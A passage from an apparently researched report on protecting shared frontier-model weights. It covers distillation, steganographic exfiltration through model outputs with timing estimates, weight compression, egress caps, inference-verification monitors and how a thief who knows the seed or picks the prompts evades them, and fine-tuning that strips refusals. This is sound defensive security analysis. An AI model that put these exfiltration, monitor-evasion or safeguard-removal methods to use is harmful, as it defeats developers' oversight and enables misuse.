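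RAND gave distillation low scores in 2024, with 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5, and marked it as an attack that could change very rapidly. "Model extraction", in the strict sense of recovering the actual weights from the model's answers, got only a 1 for OC3 and otherwise the same scores. An imperfect imitation can still matter. Anthropic points out that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In an announcement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the NSA argues that distillation lets Chinese companies keep closing the gap without paying the full cost of research and computing. A student model can also become better than the examples it learned from if its owner trains it further.

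Access by account gives pre-release models some protection against distillation, because the developer has only a few known customers and a partner that suddenly sent millions of similar questions would stand out. Government testing could also look suspicious, since evaluators send many repetitive questions about a narrow skill. The September advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists this among the immediate actions for US companies. The agencies want legitimate researchers to know about this practice, but if a developer forgot to exempt a tester, the tester might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

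Someone with the weights could distil the model far more effectively than a customer could. They could ask as many questions as their hardware allowed, without the developer seeing them, and read any reasoning the developer normally hides. They would also see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, whereas a customer usually sees only the chosen token, so the student would learn more from each answer. If the copy had reduced safeguards, the student could also learn from answers the public model would refuse to give. A dishonest holder could do all this and still delete the original file on day 30 as agreed.

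## Moving the weights out, and limiting what can leave

A thief who has broken into a holder's network and can read the weights still has to get them out. This may be the hardest part of the theft, because the file is so large. A password fits in a single message, but somebody may notice if a server suddenly sends out 3.6 terabytes, the file size in the earlier example.

### How long a hidden theft takes

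*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a careful thief would need to steal a model's weights. In its scenario, the thief remotely controls a server that answers users' questions, and can read the unencrypted weights but can't plug in a drive to copy them. The defender inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only what looks like ordinary answers. The thief therefore opens fake accounts, asks questions, and has the server hide small pieces of the weights in its replies. Hiding data inside innocent-looking content is called steganography.

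The number of days this takes is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where

- M is the size of the model in bits
- c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original (1 if the thief doesn't compress the file)
- E is the number of bits the server sends to each account per day
- N is the number of accounts the thief uses
- s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data

If the defender has a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of going undetected for all T days of the theft is (1 − p)^T.

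In the text-only case, M is 2.88 × 10^13 bits, which is 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. The thief has 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, about 240,000 bits, and a tenth of that can carry hidden data. The thief therefore extracts 4.8 × 10^9 bits a day and needs 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, to get the whole file. With p at 0.001, the thief succeeds 0.25% of the time. If the thief can shrink the file to 1/32 of its size, the theft takes 187.5 days and succeeds 83% of the time.

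The detection probability is probably the least certain of these inputs. Raising it to 1% a day cuts the thief's chance of success in the compressed case from 83% to 15%. A thief who sends more data per day presumably gets caught sooner, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed p doesn't account for this.

The kind of output matters even more than compression. The table applies the formula to the other usage profiles, with the same 200,000 accounts. The last row describes a possible future service with live video.

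| What each account receives per day | Full file | File at 1/32 size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The host of a shared copy should therefore run the language model on a separate machine from any system that sends out images or sound. That system can generate them from the model's text, so that the server holding the weights sends out only text.

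### A small test site

A government testing an unreleased model may have only a few dozen testers, so it doesn't have to worry about 200,000 fake accounts. But their tests can still produce a lot of text, because an AI agent may work on a single task for many hours.

Suppose, for illustration, that a site does ten long test runs a day and each produces 100 million tokens. At four characters per token, the full record of one run is about 3.2 × 10^9 bits, or 400 megabytes. If all the records leave the site and a thief can use a tenth of the bits, stealing the full file takes 9,000 days and stealing the compressed file takes 281. This is not much slower than the theft from a public service with 100 million users.

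If only short summaries can leave, moving the compressed file out would take about 300 years and the full file nearly 10,000, even with a generous limit of one megabyte per run, which is more than 300 pages.

The 30-day limit on government access also helps. In that time, a thief at the site that exports full records could extract about 11% of the compressed file, and Brown and colleagues assume a partial model is worth far less than a complete one. If the holder deletes the weights on time, this kind of theft would probably fail even if nobody noticed it.

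But these long times apply only if hidden text is the only way out. An open 10-gigabit link could carry the full file in 48 minutes and the compressed one in 90 seconds. One portable drive can also hold the whole file uncompressed.

### How far the weights compress

The 83% success rate depends on shrinking the file to 1/32 of its size, which leaves half a bit per weight. Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, often to a half or a quarter of the 16-bit size, but they need the compressed model to run quickly and perform well immediately. A thief can accept much more damage and repair it later by retraining. Brown and colleagues tested this by replacing small groups of weights with the closest match from a list of common patterns, then fine-tuning the rebuilt model.

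The method worked well on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters. The original scored 56.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives about 25. The rebuilt model scored 54.9 at 1.15 bits per parameter, about 14-fold compression, which the paper rounds to 16. The retraining used a billion tokens, around 0.01% of the original training data. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6, so the knowledge came from the compressed file. At 0.58 bits per parameter, close to the 1/32 case, the score fell to 48.4.

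Qwen2-7B did much worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.5 bits per parameter, below the score of the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model. A thief would have done better to download the smaller model for free. However, Qwen2-7B got only 50 million tokens of retraining, a twentieth as much, and a real thief could do more. It isn't clear how much of the loss more retraining would recover.

The most alarming figure in the paper is 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, to 0.1 bits per parameter. At that ratio, the text-only theft would take 37.5 days and succeed 96% of the time. But Brown and colleagues based the figure on weight error, the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, rather than tests of ability, because they lacked the computing resources for full evaluations of this model. Small errors can build up as a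 calculation passes through dozens of layers, so the compressed model may not keep the original's abilities.

The best-supported compression figure is therefore about 14-fold, for a model roughly a thousandth the size of a leading one. In the text-only case, this gives 431 days and a 65% chance of success. Larger models had lower weight error at the same compression, so leading models may compress better. But MMLU questions require only single answers, and the damage would probably show up more on long tasks, as with distilled models.

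For someone planning defences, the final size of the stolen file matters more than the compression ratio. If a developer already runs its model at 4 bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks the file less than fourfold, but the thief still ends up with about 260 gigabytes, the same as if the model had started at a higher precision.

### Changing the weights to make theft harder

Developers could try to slow thieves down by making their models harder to compress. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned another small Qwen model with a penalty on correlations between the rows of its weight matrices, because numbers that look more random compress less well. This made the model only 3–10% harder to compress. In the text-only case, that would lengthen the time needed to move the weights out from 187.5 days to at most 206.

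They also tested a "moving target" defence, which keeps changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers. For example, the part of a model that relates words to each other depends on a product of two matrices, W_Qᵀ W_K. The defender can pick any invertible matrix O, replace W_K with O W_K and replace W_Q with (O⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q. Both matrices change, but O cancels out of the product. Pieces of the model stolen on different days then wouldn't fit together.

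The thief can also use the unchanged product as a fixed reference for lining up the pieces. In a test on one layer, the researchers recovered working weights with only tens of training steps. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence might slow a thief down, but relying on it would be unwise.

*CloakLM* describes a different kind of moving-target defense, in which the defender keeps rearranging where the weights sit in the chips' memory and disguises the traffic between chips. This doesn't slow the model down, and it makes reconstructing a model by watching the memory or the connections substantially harder, which could be useful on rented machines. It presumably does much less against a thief who controls the software that runs the model, because that software has to be able to find the weights.

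Of their own three defences, Brown and colleagues preferred forensic watermarks, which help to trace a stolen copy but don't stop it from leaving.

### Capping outbound traffic

A cap on outbound data is simpler and much stronger. If a link can carry only 10 gigabytes out of a building in a month, nobody can steal more than that through it each month, even if they fully control the servers inside.

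*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Its control SC-7(10) requires hardware that limits the traffic leaving a weight enclave, the isolated part of a network that contains the only systems with direct access to the weights. A thief who had taken over the servers might be able to switch off a limit set in software. The organisation must set the hardware limit low enough that theft would take unacceptably long for the thief even if nobody detected it, and must test whether data can get out.

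The control depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, which is doubtful for a big commercial service. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about a terabyte, so a cap alone would delay a thief by about a day. These estimates are rough. Even a day's delay could be useful if the defender has good monitoring and can respond in time.

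Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early detailed proposal from 2024, gave a more favourable estimate of the ratio. It suggested that a company's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters. Even so, it gave only about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful layer of defence. That estimate of lifetime output now looks too low for popular models. According to a comment under Rinberg's post, OpenAI's paid interface alone was processing about 8.6 trillion tokens a day by October 2025, although most of those were probably input.

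Caps suit a small test site much better because it has no customers to serve. If the site in the example caps its output at the ten one-megabyte summaries it sends each day, a file compressed to 1/32 of its size would take 31 years to leave, even if the thief could use every bit of that output. This estimate doesn't depend on how well the thief hides data or how alert the defender is.

If the site exports its full records, it needs a cap of about 4 gigabytes a day. A thief who took over the whole link could then get the same compressed file out in 28 days, just inside the 30-day window. This would stop all the site's normal traffic for four weeks, which someone would surely notice, but it would be better not to depend on that.

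The main way to lower the cap is to keep outputs inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves, combining results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. A government tester would then grade the runs inside and release only scores and selected passages. Staff who wanted to read a full record would have to go to the site, which is inconvenient but probably tolerable for 30 days.

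Compressing the outputs also helps. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to predict the text of a chatbot's answers, so that the sender transmitted only what the small model couldn't predict. With small add-ons trained for particular topics, this shrank the answers to about a tenth of their original size without losing any text. At the test site, that would allow a cap of 0.4 gigabytes a day, and the compressed weights would take 281 days to send even if the thief had the entire link. However, the sender and receiver must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and a tiny difference between their machines can garble the rest of a message.

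They also tried methods that don't preserve the exact text. Asking the model to rewrite its answers briefly shrank them to about 3% of their original size. In a more extreme method, a weaker model asks the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about a problem, so only ten bits have to leave. Of the problems that the weaker model had failed but the stronger one could solve, the weaker model then solved 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. Much of the gain came from the weaker model checking its own work. On one set of competition maths problems that the stronger model could solve, the weaker model did slightly better answering its own questions than having the stronger model answer them. These methods could be useful for serving customers, but a safety tester needs to see the stronger model's original output.

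At least one developer already caps the rate at which data can leave its systems. *Activating ASL3 protections* announced Anthropic's "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025. The company treats unusual traffic as a sign of possible theft and expects to tighten the limits over time.

### Checking answers against the model

A cap limits how much a thief can send in total. Inference verification checks that outputs match what the model should have produced, which limits how much of that total can be stolen data.

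A language model picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so someone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers log every prompt, answer and seed, and have a separate, trusted server recheck a random sample.

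Honest answers don't always match, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. This can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied, so the verifier has to accept every token that rounding differences alone could have produced. If it would accept k tokens at a position, a thief can hide at most log₂ k bits there, which is one bit for two tokens and none for one. In the experiments, the verifier would accept more than one token at only about 2% of positions.

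The researchers tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, verification cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. That slows a thief by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

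Verification helps less against the thief in Brown and colleagues' model, who could never use every bit. That thief hides about five bits per word, so by a rough conversion, verification makes the theft about 40 times slower. The theft would still take about 20 years instead of 187.5 days.

A thief who pays for the answers would also have to spend about $11 million to extract a one-terabyte model, assuming $25 per million output tokens and the maximum data in each. A commenter under *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, a forum post about the paper, estimated $1.4 million, but seems to have confused bits with bytes. A 200-fold slowdown would raise the $11 million to more than $2 billion, and training a model might then be the better option for the thief.

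Checking takes fairly little compute, because the verifier can process a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token. It also doesn't have to check every message. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, although confirming that something is wrong may require a much larger sample.

Rinberg and colleagues make demanding assumptions. The verification server must be honest, the logs must be complete and tamper-evident, and the thief must not be able to predict which answers will be checked or influence the random numbers. They also assume no physical theft or side channels. Verification only detects hidden data, so someone still has to block the traffic or investigate, and the researchers say it isn't enough on its own.

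Verification is also awkward for a shared copy, because the verifier needs the weights and sees the prompts. If the developer runs the verifier, it learns the secret test questions that may have been the reason for sharing the model. If the holder runs it, the weights sit on one more machine, and the developer has to trust the holder to check itself.

More recent tests have had mixed results. The 2025 method classes a token as dangerous only if it is both unlikely under the seed and ranked low by the model, but the 2025 paper left open how to combine evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, this rule flagged between 98% and 100% of honest streams. It also completely missed a thief who didn't know the seed,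 because that thief used only tokens the model ranked highly.

Their own monitor builds up evidence gradually. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. The full version averages seven such scores, for different degrees of mismatch. Honest traffic doesn't push the score up on average, so it rarely gets very high. With an alarm at 200, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts and the software stay similar to those used to set q.

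This monitor caught a thief who didn't know the seed in every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can do better by changing tokens only where the top choices are nearly tied. The monitor caught such a thief on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but failed to catch one on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

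At 0.03 bits per token, sending out even the 1/32-size file would take about 80 years at the test site's billion tokens a day. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. A thief who had already copied a backup encrypted with that key could then open it.

Thieves may also be able to choose the prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that chosen prompts reduce the slowdown from about 200-fold to between 60-fold and 118-fold.

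### Ways around the link

Caps and verification protect only the link they are installed on. Backups, maintenance connections and logs may have their own routes out of the building, and verification creates more logs. Redwood Research points to side channels such as the timing of messages, which could carry small amounts of data past a system that only counts bits.

The physical route is harder to close, because the site needs it. Under the draft SL5 standard, any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The site will therefore have an approved way to carry the whole model out, and it probably received the weights that way. An insider who can misuse this procedure and also get the key doesn't need to compress or hide anything. The cap doesn't limit this route, but two-person rules and searches at the exit would help.

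A thief may not need to move the weights. Someone who controls the servers can run the model where it is and send out only the results, such as a working attack on a particular system, which might take up a few kilobytes. The cap may not stop distillation either. If the answers averaged 4 kilobytes, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would total 0.6 gigabytes, less than four hours' worth of the test site's 4-gigabyte daily allowance.

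Finally, the holder controls the cap. It can raise the limit or plug in a second cable, and the developer might never find out.

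## Which safeguards survive once someone holds the weights

Most of the safeguards around a commercial model, such as filters, logs, usage limits and account bans, are part of the developer's service, so a thief who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere is not subject to them. A developer could package a filter with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable such tools.

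Their review covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nearly all the public evidence on this subject comes from such models, and it applies fairly well to stolen models, because a thief can do the same things to a model as someone who downloaded it.

The remaining safeguards come from training, so they are in the file.

| Safeguard | Where it is | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer's servers | Gone |
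| Monitoring, rate limits and bans | Developer's servers | Gone |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Still there, but cheap to train away |
| Dangerous knowledge suppressed after the main training ("unlearning") | In the weights | Often comes back after a little fine-tuning |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of the training data | Not in the file | The thief must teach it or supply it with each request |

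### Trained refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after they have taught it nearly everything else. They give it examples of such requests and reward refusals until it is likely to refuse similar ones. The knowledge it would need to answer mostly stays in the weights, so someone who has them can fine-tune the model to answer again.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how well refusals hold up in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of these were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The team tried nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, and searched for the settings that did the most damage. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. They counted an attack only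 if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies but has lost its knowledge is of little use to a criminal.

Every model, including the five defended ones, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Larger size doesn't seem to help either. Under one of the attacks, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 and the 8-billion version scored 0.83, though the team tested only two models of roughly the larger size.

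Careless tampering can ruin a model. Without the 90% rule, one model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. But a thief who ruins a copy still has the original file and can start again. Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, so an honest holder could accidentally make its copy less safe by adapting it for ordinary office work.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attempt by OpenAI on a larger model, with far more resources. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b for download, the company tried to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, which describes a capable thief fairly well.

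The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. When they rewarded compliance, the refusal rate fell close to 0%, and the model did as well as before on a test of hard science questions.

They then trained it on specialist biology material and on searching the web, and its biology scores rose a lot. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest.

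The model's hacking hardly improved after the team trained it on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

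OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results, which showed that even the fine-tuned version was generally weaker than o3 and only slightly better at biology than models people could already download. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a stolen pre-release model, which is likely to be stronger than anything the public can use. The hacking result isn't very reassuring either, because Claude Mythos Preview has already completed a 32-step simulated attack. A thief with its weights wouldn't have to add any ability, only remove whatever refusals got in the way.

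A thief who steals a shared copy may not even have to remove the safeguards, since developers often give CAISI models with safeguards already reduced or removed. Sometimes this probably means only that the developer switches off filters on its servers. According to TechInformed, when CAISI and its British counterpart compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American closed models, they tested the American ones with "system-level safeguards disabled". The weights of those American models may still have contained trained refusals.

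Developers also make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they train to comply with every request. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 for their biology comparison. If the holder has the weights of such a version, a thief who steals them doesn't need to remove any refusals.

### Knowledge the model never learned

It is much harder to restore knowledge that was never in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the training data for some of them. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which amounted to 8–9% of the documents.

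The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions about dangerous biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. (The questions were a relatively harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge.)

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning those subjects after 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text). Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the best earlier defences.

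The 10,000-step attack is cheap in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two AI chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, note that thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". That estimate is about right for a small model, although finishing in minutes would take more than two chips.

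Doing this to a leading model would cost more. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of weights, 10,000 steps on the 1.8-trillion-weight model from the earlier example would take about 8,900 chip-hours and cost roughly $35,000. It could cost much less, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. This might deter a hobbyist, but it would be negligible to a state that had just spent millions on stealing the file.

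O'Brien and colleagues think that data is more likely than computing power to limit an attacker. The biology documents they used belong to a project that cost more than $200,000, even though its creators deliberately kept them fairly harmless. Dangerous material would be harder to collect, and judging it would take experts. That difficulty should stop many criminals, but probably not a government with its own weapons scientists. Data also seems to be less of an obstacle for hacking, where competition challenges and reports of past software flaws are public.

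Filtering also did little against an attacker who gave the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking, a second defence that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material, made models worse at using the abstract. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked, even in combination.

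This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. How much it matters for long practical tasks is unclear. Experts are better than beginners at finding and using technical information, so a model trained on a subject may also do this better than an untrained model with a search engine. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

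OpenAI had less success with filtering. It cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half, but the model still did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without that cut. A model trained on half of the available papers on a subject can still learn most of it, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*. It suggests that filtering has to remove nearly all the material on a subject to work. It isn't clear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need even stricter filtering.

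### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters that Moonshot announced in October 2026, is the most advanced model whose developer has published the effect of removing training data. Moonshot said it didn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It therefore removed hacking-related material from the training data but kept general coding material.

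*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the removal and 33% for the previous model. The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still gained 48 of the 57.5 points it would have gained without it.

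One likely reason is that the removal came late. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from the mid-training data and reinforcement learning tasks, which come after the first and largest stage of training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) says the model has the same base as Kimi K3. If so, the base had presumably already learned whatever its original data contained about hacking, and Moonshot mainly removed further practice.

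Another reason is that a good hacker needs many of the same skills as a good programmer. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, run it and work out why it crashes has done part of the work of exploiting it. Much of biology can do without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but it's hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to find bugs from a model it sells for fixing them. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open questions about filtering.

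The 81% is also the score of the model as Moonshot trained it. Someone with the weights could restore the missing practice by fine-tuning, and the 9.5-point gap roughly indicates how much they would gain. Refusals probably wouldn't be much of an obstacle. TechInformed reports that in the government tests of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to develop exploits.

### Will tamper resistance improve?

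Defences will probably improve. *Deep Ignorance* improved on earlier ones by more than a factor of ten with a fairly simple filter, and other methods are in development. According to The Decoder, the British institute has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. A defence that held for half a year would therefore be almost as useful as a permanent one, because by then anyone could download a similar model.

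But current defences fall far short of half a year, and claims about them have tended not to hold up in outside testing. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile fine-tuning examples, while other researchers have found in tests that the best methods withstand several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues found much the same when they applied seven published defences to three models. Four of the defences made almost no difference on the two models that already had refusal training. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities while leaving most of their harmfulness. The last, TAR, reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

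Tuning a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack cut one model's harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but a full-strength attack still brought every tuned model to at least 0.82. A thief has no reason to choose the weak attack. All the defences tested were meant to preserve a model's refusals, so the results give little evidence about how much protection data filtering could provide.

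Unlearning looks no better. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods tend to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. They cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. They rate data filtering as one of the most durable defences, but still recommend combining it with others. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, which releases open-weight models itself and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

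The developer can't update the safeguards in a stolen copy. It can improve the filters on its own service every week, but those improvements don't reach the thief, who can also use any attack published after the theft. Only one person or team has to succeed for many others to gain access. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves.

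A developer deciding whether to share weights now would therefore be unwise to count on refusals or unlearning at all. Thorough filtering of training data may delay biological misuse somewhat, mostly by thieves who lack the data to reverse it.

### Testing for knowledge the developer removed

Even if filtering worked well for the largest models, it would be an awkward way to protect a shared copy, because the tester usually wants to measure the knowledge that the filter removes. The classified benchmark under the June executive order is about hacking. A model trained without hacking material might do badly on it, which would show that the filter worked but not what the unfiltered model could do.

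If the developer plans to release only the filtered model, the low score is the correct result, and the tester should mainly check how easily fine-tuning raises it. But some developers want to provide the dangerous skill. For example, a version of Mythos that was bad at finding flaws would be useless to Anthropic's Glasswing partners.

Someone also has to measure the filter's effect. Moonshot knew that the filter had lowered the score by 9.5 points because it could compare K3.1 Pro with a version that hadn't been filtered. The unfiltered version is the more dangerous of the two, and a developer that makes one should probably never let its weights leave the company.

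Developers might be able to supply sensitive knowledge separately from the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep a filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive material. A government tester could do the same with its own classified documents, so a thief would have to steal both the model and the documents. But the test might underestimate what a model could do if it had learned the material in training, and the approach works better for facts than for skills such as hacking.

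A more modest option is to leave out knowledge that a particular tester doesn't need. People who test hacking have little use for a model that can explain how to make a biological virus more infectious. With ordinary filtering of the training data, the developer would have to retrain the whole model for each tester, which would be very expensive. Testers would also get a different model from the one on sale, when officials have asked for a version as close to launch as possible.

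In July 2026 Anthropic published a method, described by Tse and colleagues, that avoids the retraining. It confines selected abilities to separate modules during the main training, so the developer can leave a module out of a given copy. So far this has worked only at small scale, and a copy for hacking tests would still need the hacking module.

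## Why a thief's elicitation budget has no fixed ceiling

When a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have stopped too early. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, and an elicitation budget is everything available for doing so, including computing power, expertise and time. Testers mostly have to set their budget before they start. A thief who has the weights can keep trying for as long as the results seem worth it, so a stolen copy could prove more capable than even careful tests suggested.

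### Five ways to spend

The budget has five parts: tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), the number of attempts, further training, tools built around the model, and calendar time. The table compares a government tester who has the model for 30 days, a customer whose account the developer can close, and a thief who keeps the file.

| | Tester with 30 days | Customer with an account | Thief with the file |
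|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | Up to the cap in the test plan, often 2.5 to 100 million | As many as the developer's limits and prices allow | As many as the thief's chips can process |
| Number of attempts | Often 5 to 15 per task | Many, but repeated attacks may get the account closed | As many as the thief can pay for |
| Further training | Only if the developer agrees | Little or none | Any kind |
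| Tools | What staff can build in time, sometimes without internet access | Any that work through the developer's service | Any, including tools that other people publish later |
| Calendar time | 30 days or less | Until the developer closes the account | Until the model isn't worth running |

A thief may have less computing power than a tester. A tester who uses the developer's servers may be able to run hundreds of attempts at once, which a thief with a few dozen chips can't. But the tester has to spread the budget over many tasks to get a fair picture of the model, while the thief can spend everything on one target.

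*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used results from 71 hacking puzzles. Britain's AISI had given each model five attempts at each puzzle, or 355 attempts in total, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. If a model had a 1% chance of solving one of these puzzles, five attempts would produce a success only 4.9% of the time, so the tester would probably record that the model can't solve it. A thief who used all 355 attempts on that puzzle would have a 97% chance of solving it at least once. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of an attempt of this size at around $10, so 355 attempts would cost about $3,550.

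### Longer attempts

Most of the public evidence is about tokens per attempt. A model on a hacking task works as an agent, repeatedly issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Every step uses tokens, so a token cap ends the attempt after a certain amount of work, even if the model was close to succeeding.

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, each reran some of their private tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work to help them keep track of it. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Models from November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

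Longer attacks show a similar pattern. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% in relative terms, with no sign of levelling off. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview was later the first to complete, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Opus 4.6 averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Getting this improvement required no particular technical skill, so a thief who knew little about hacking could get it too.

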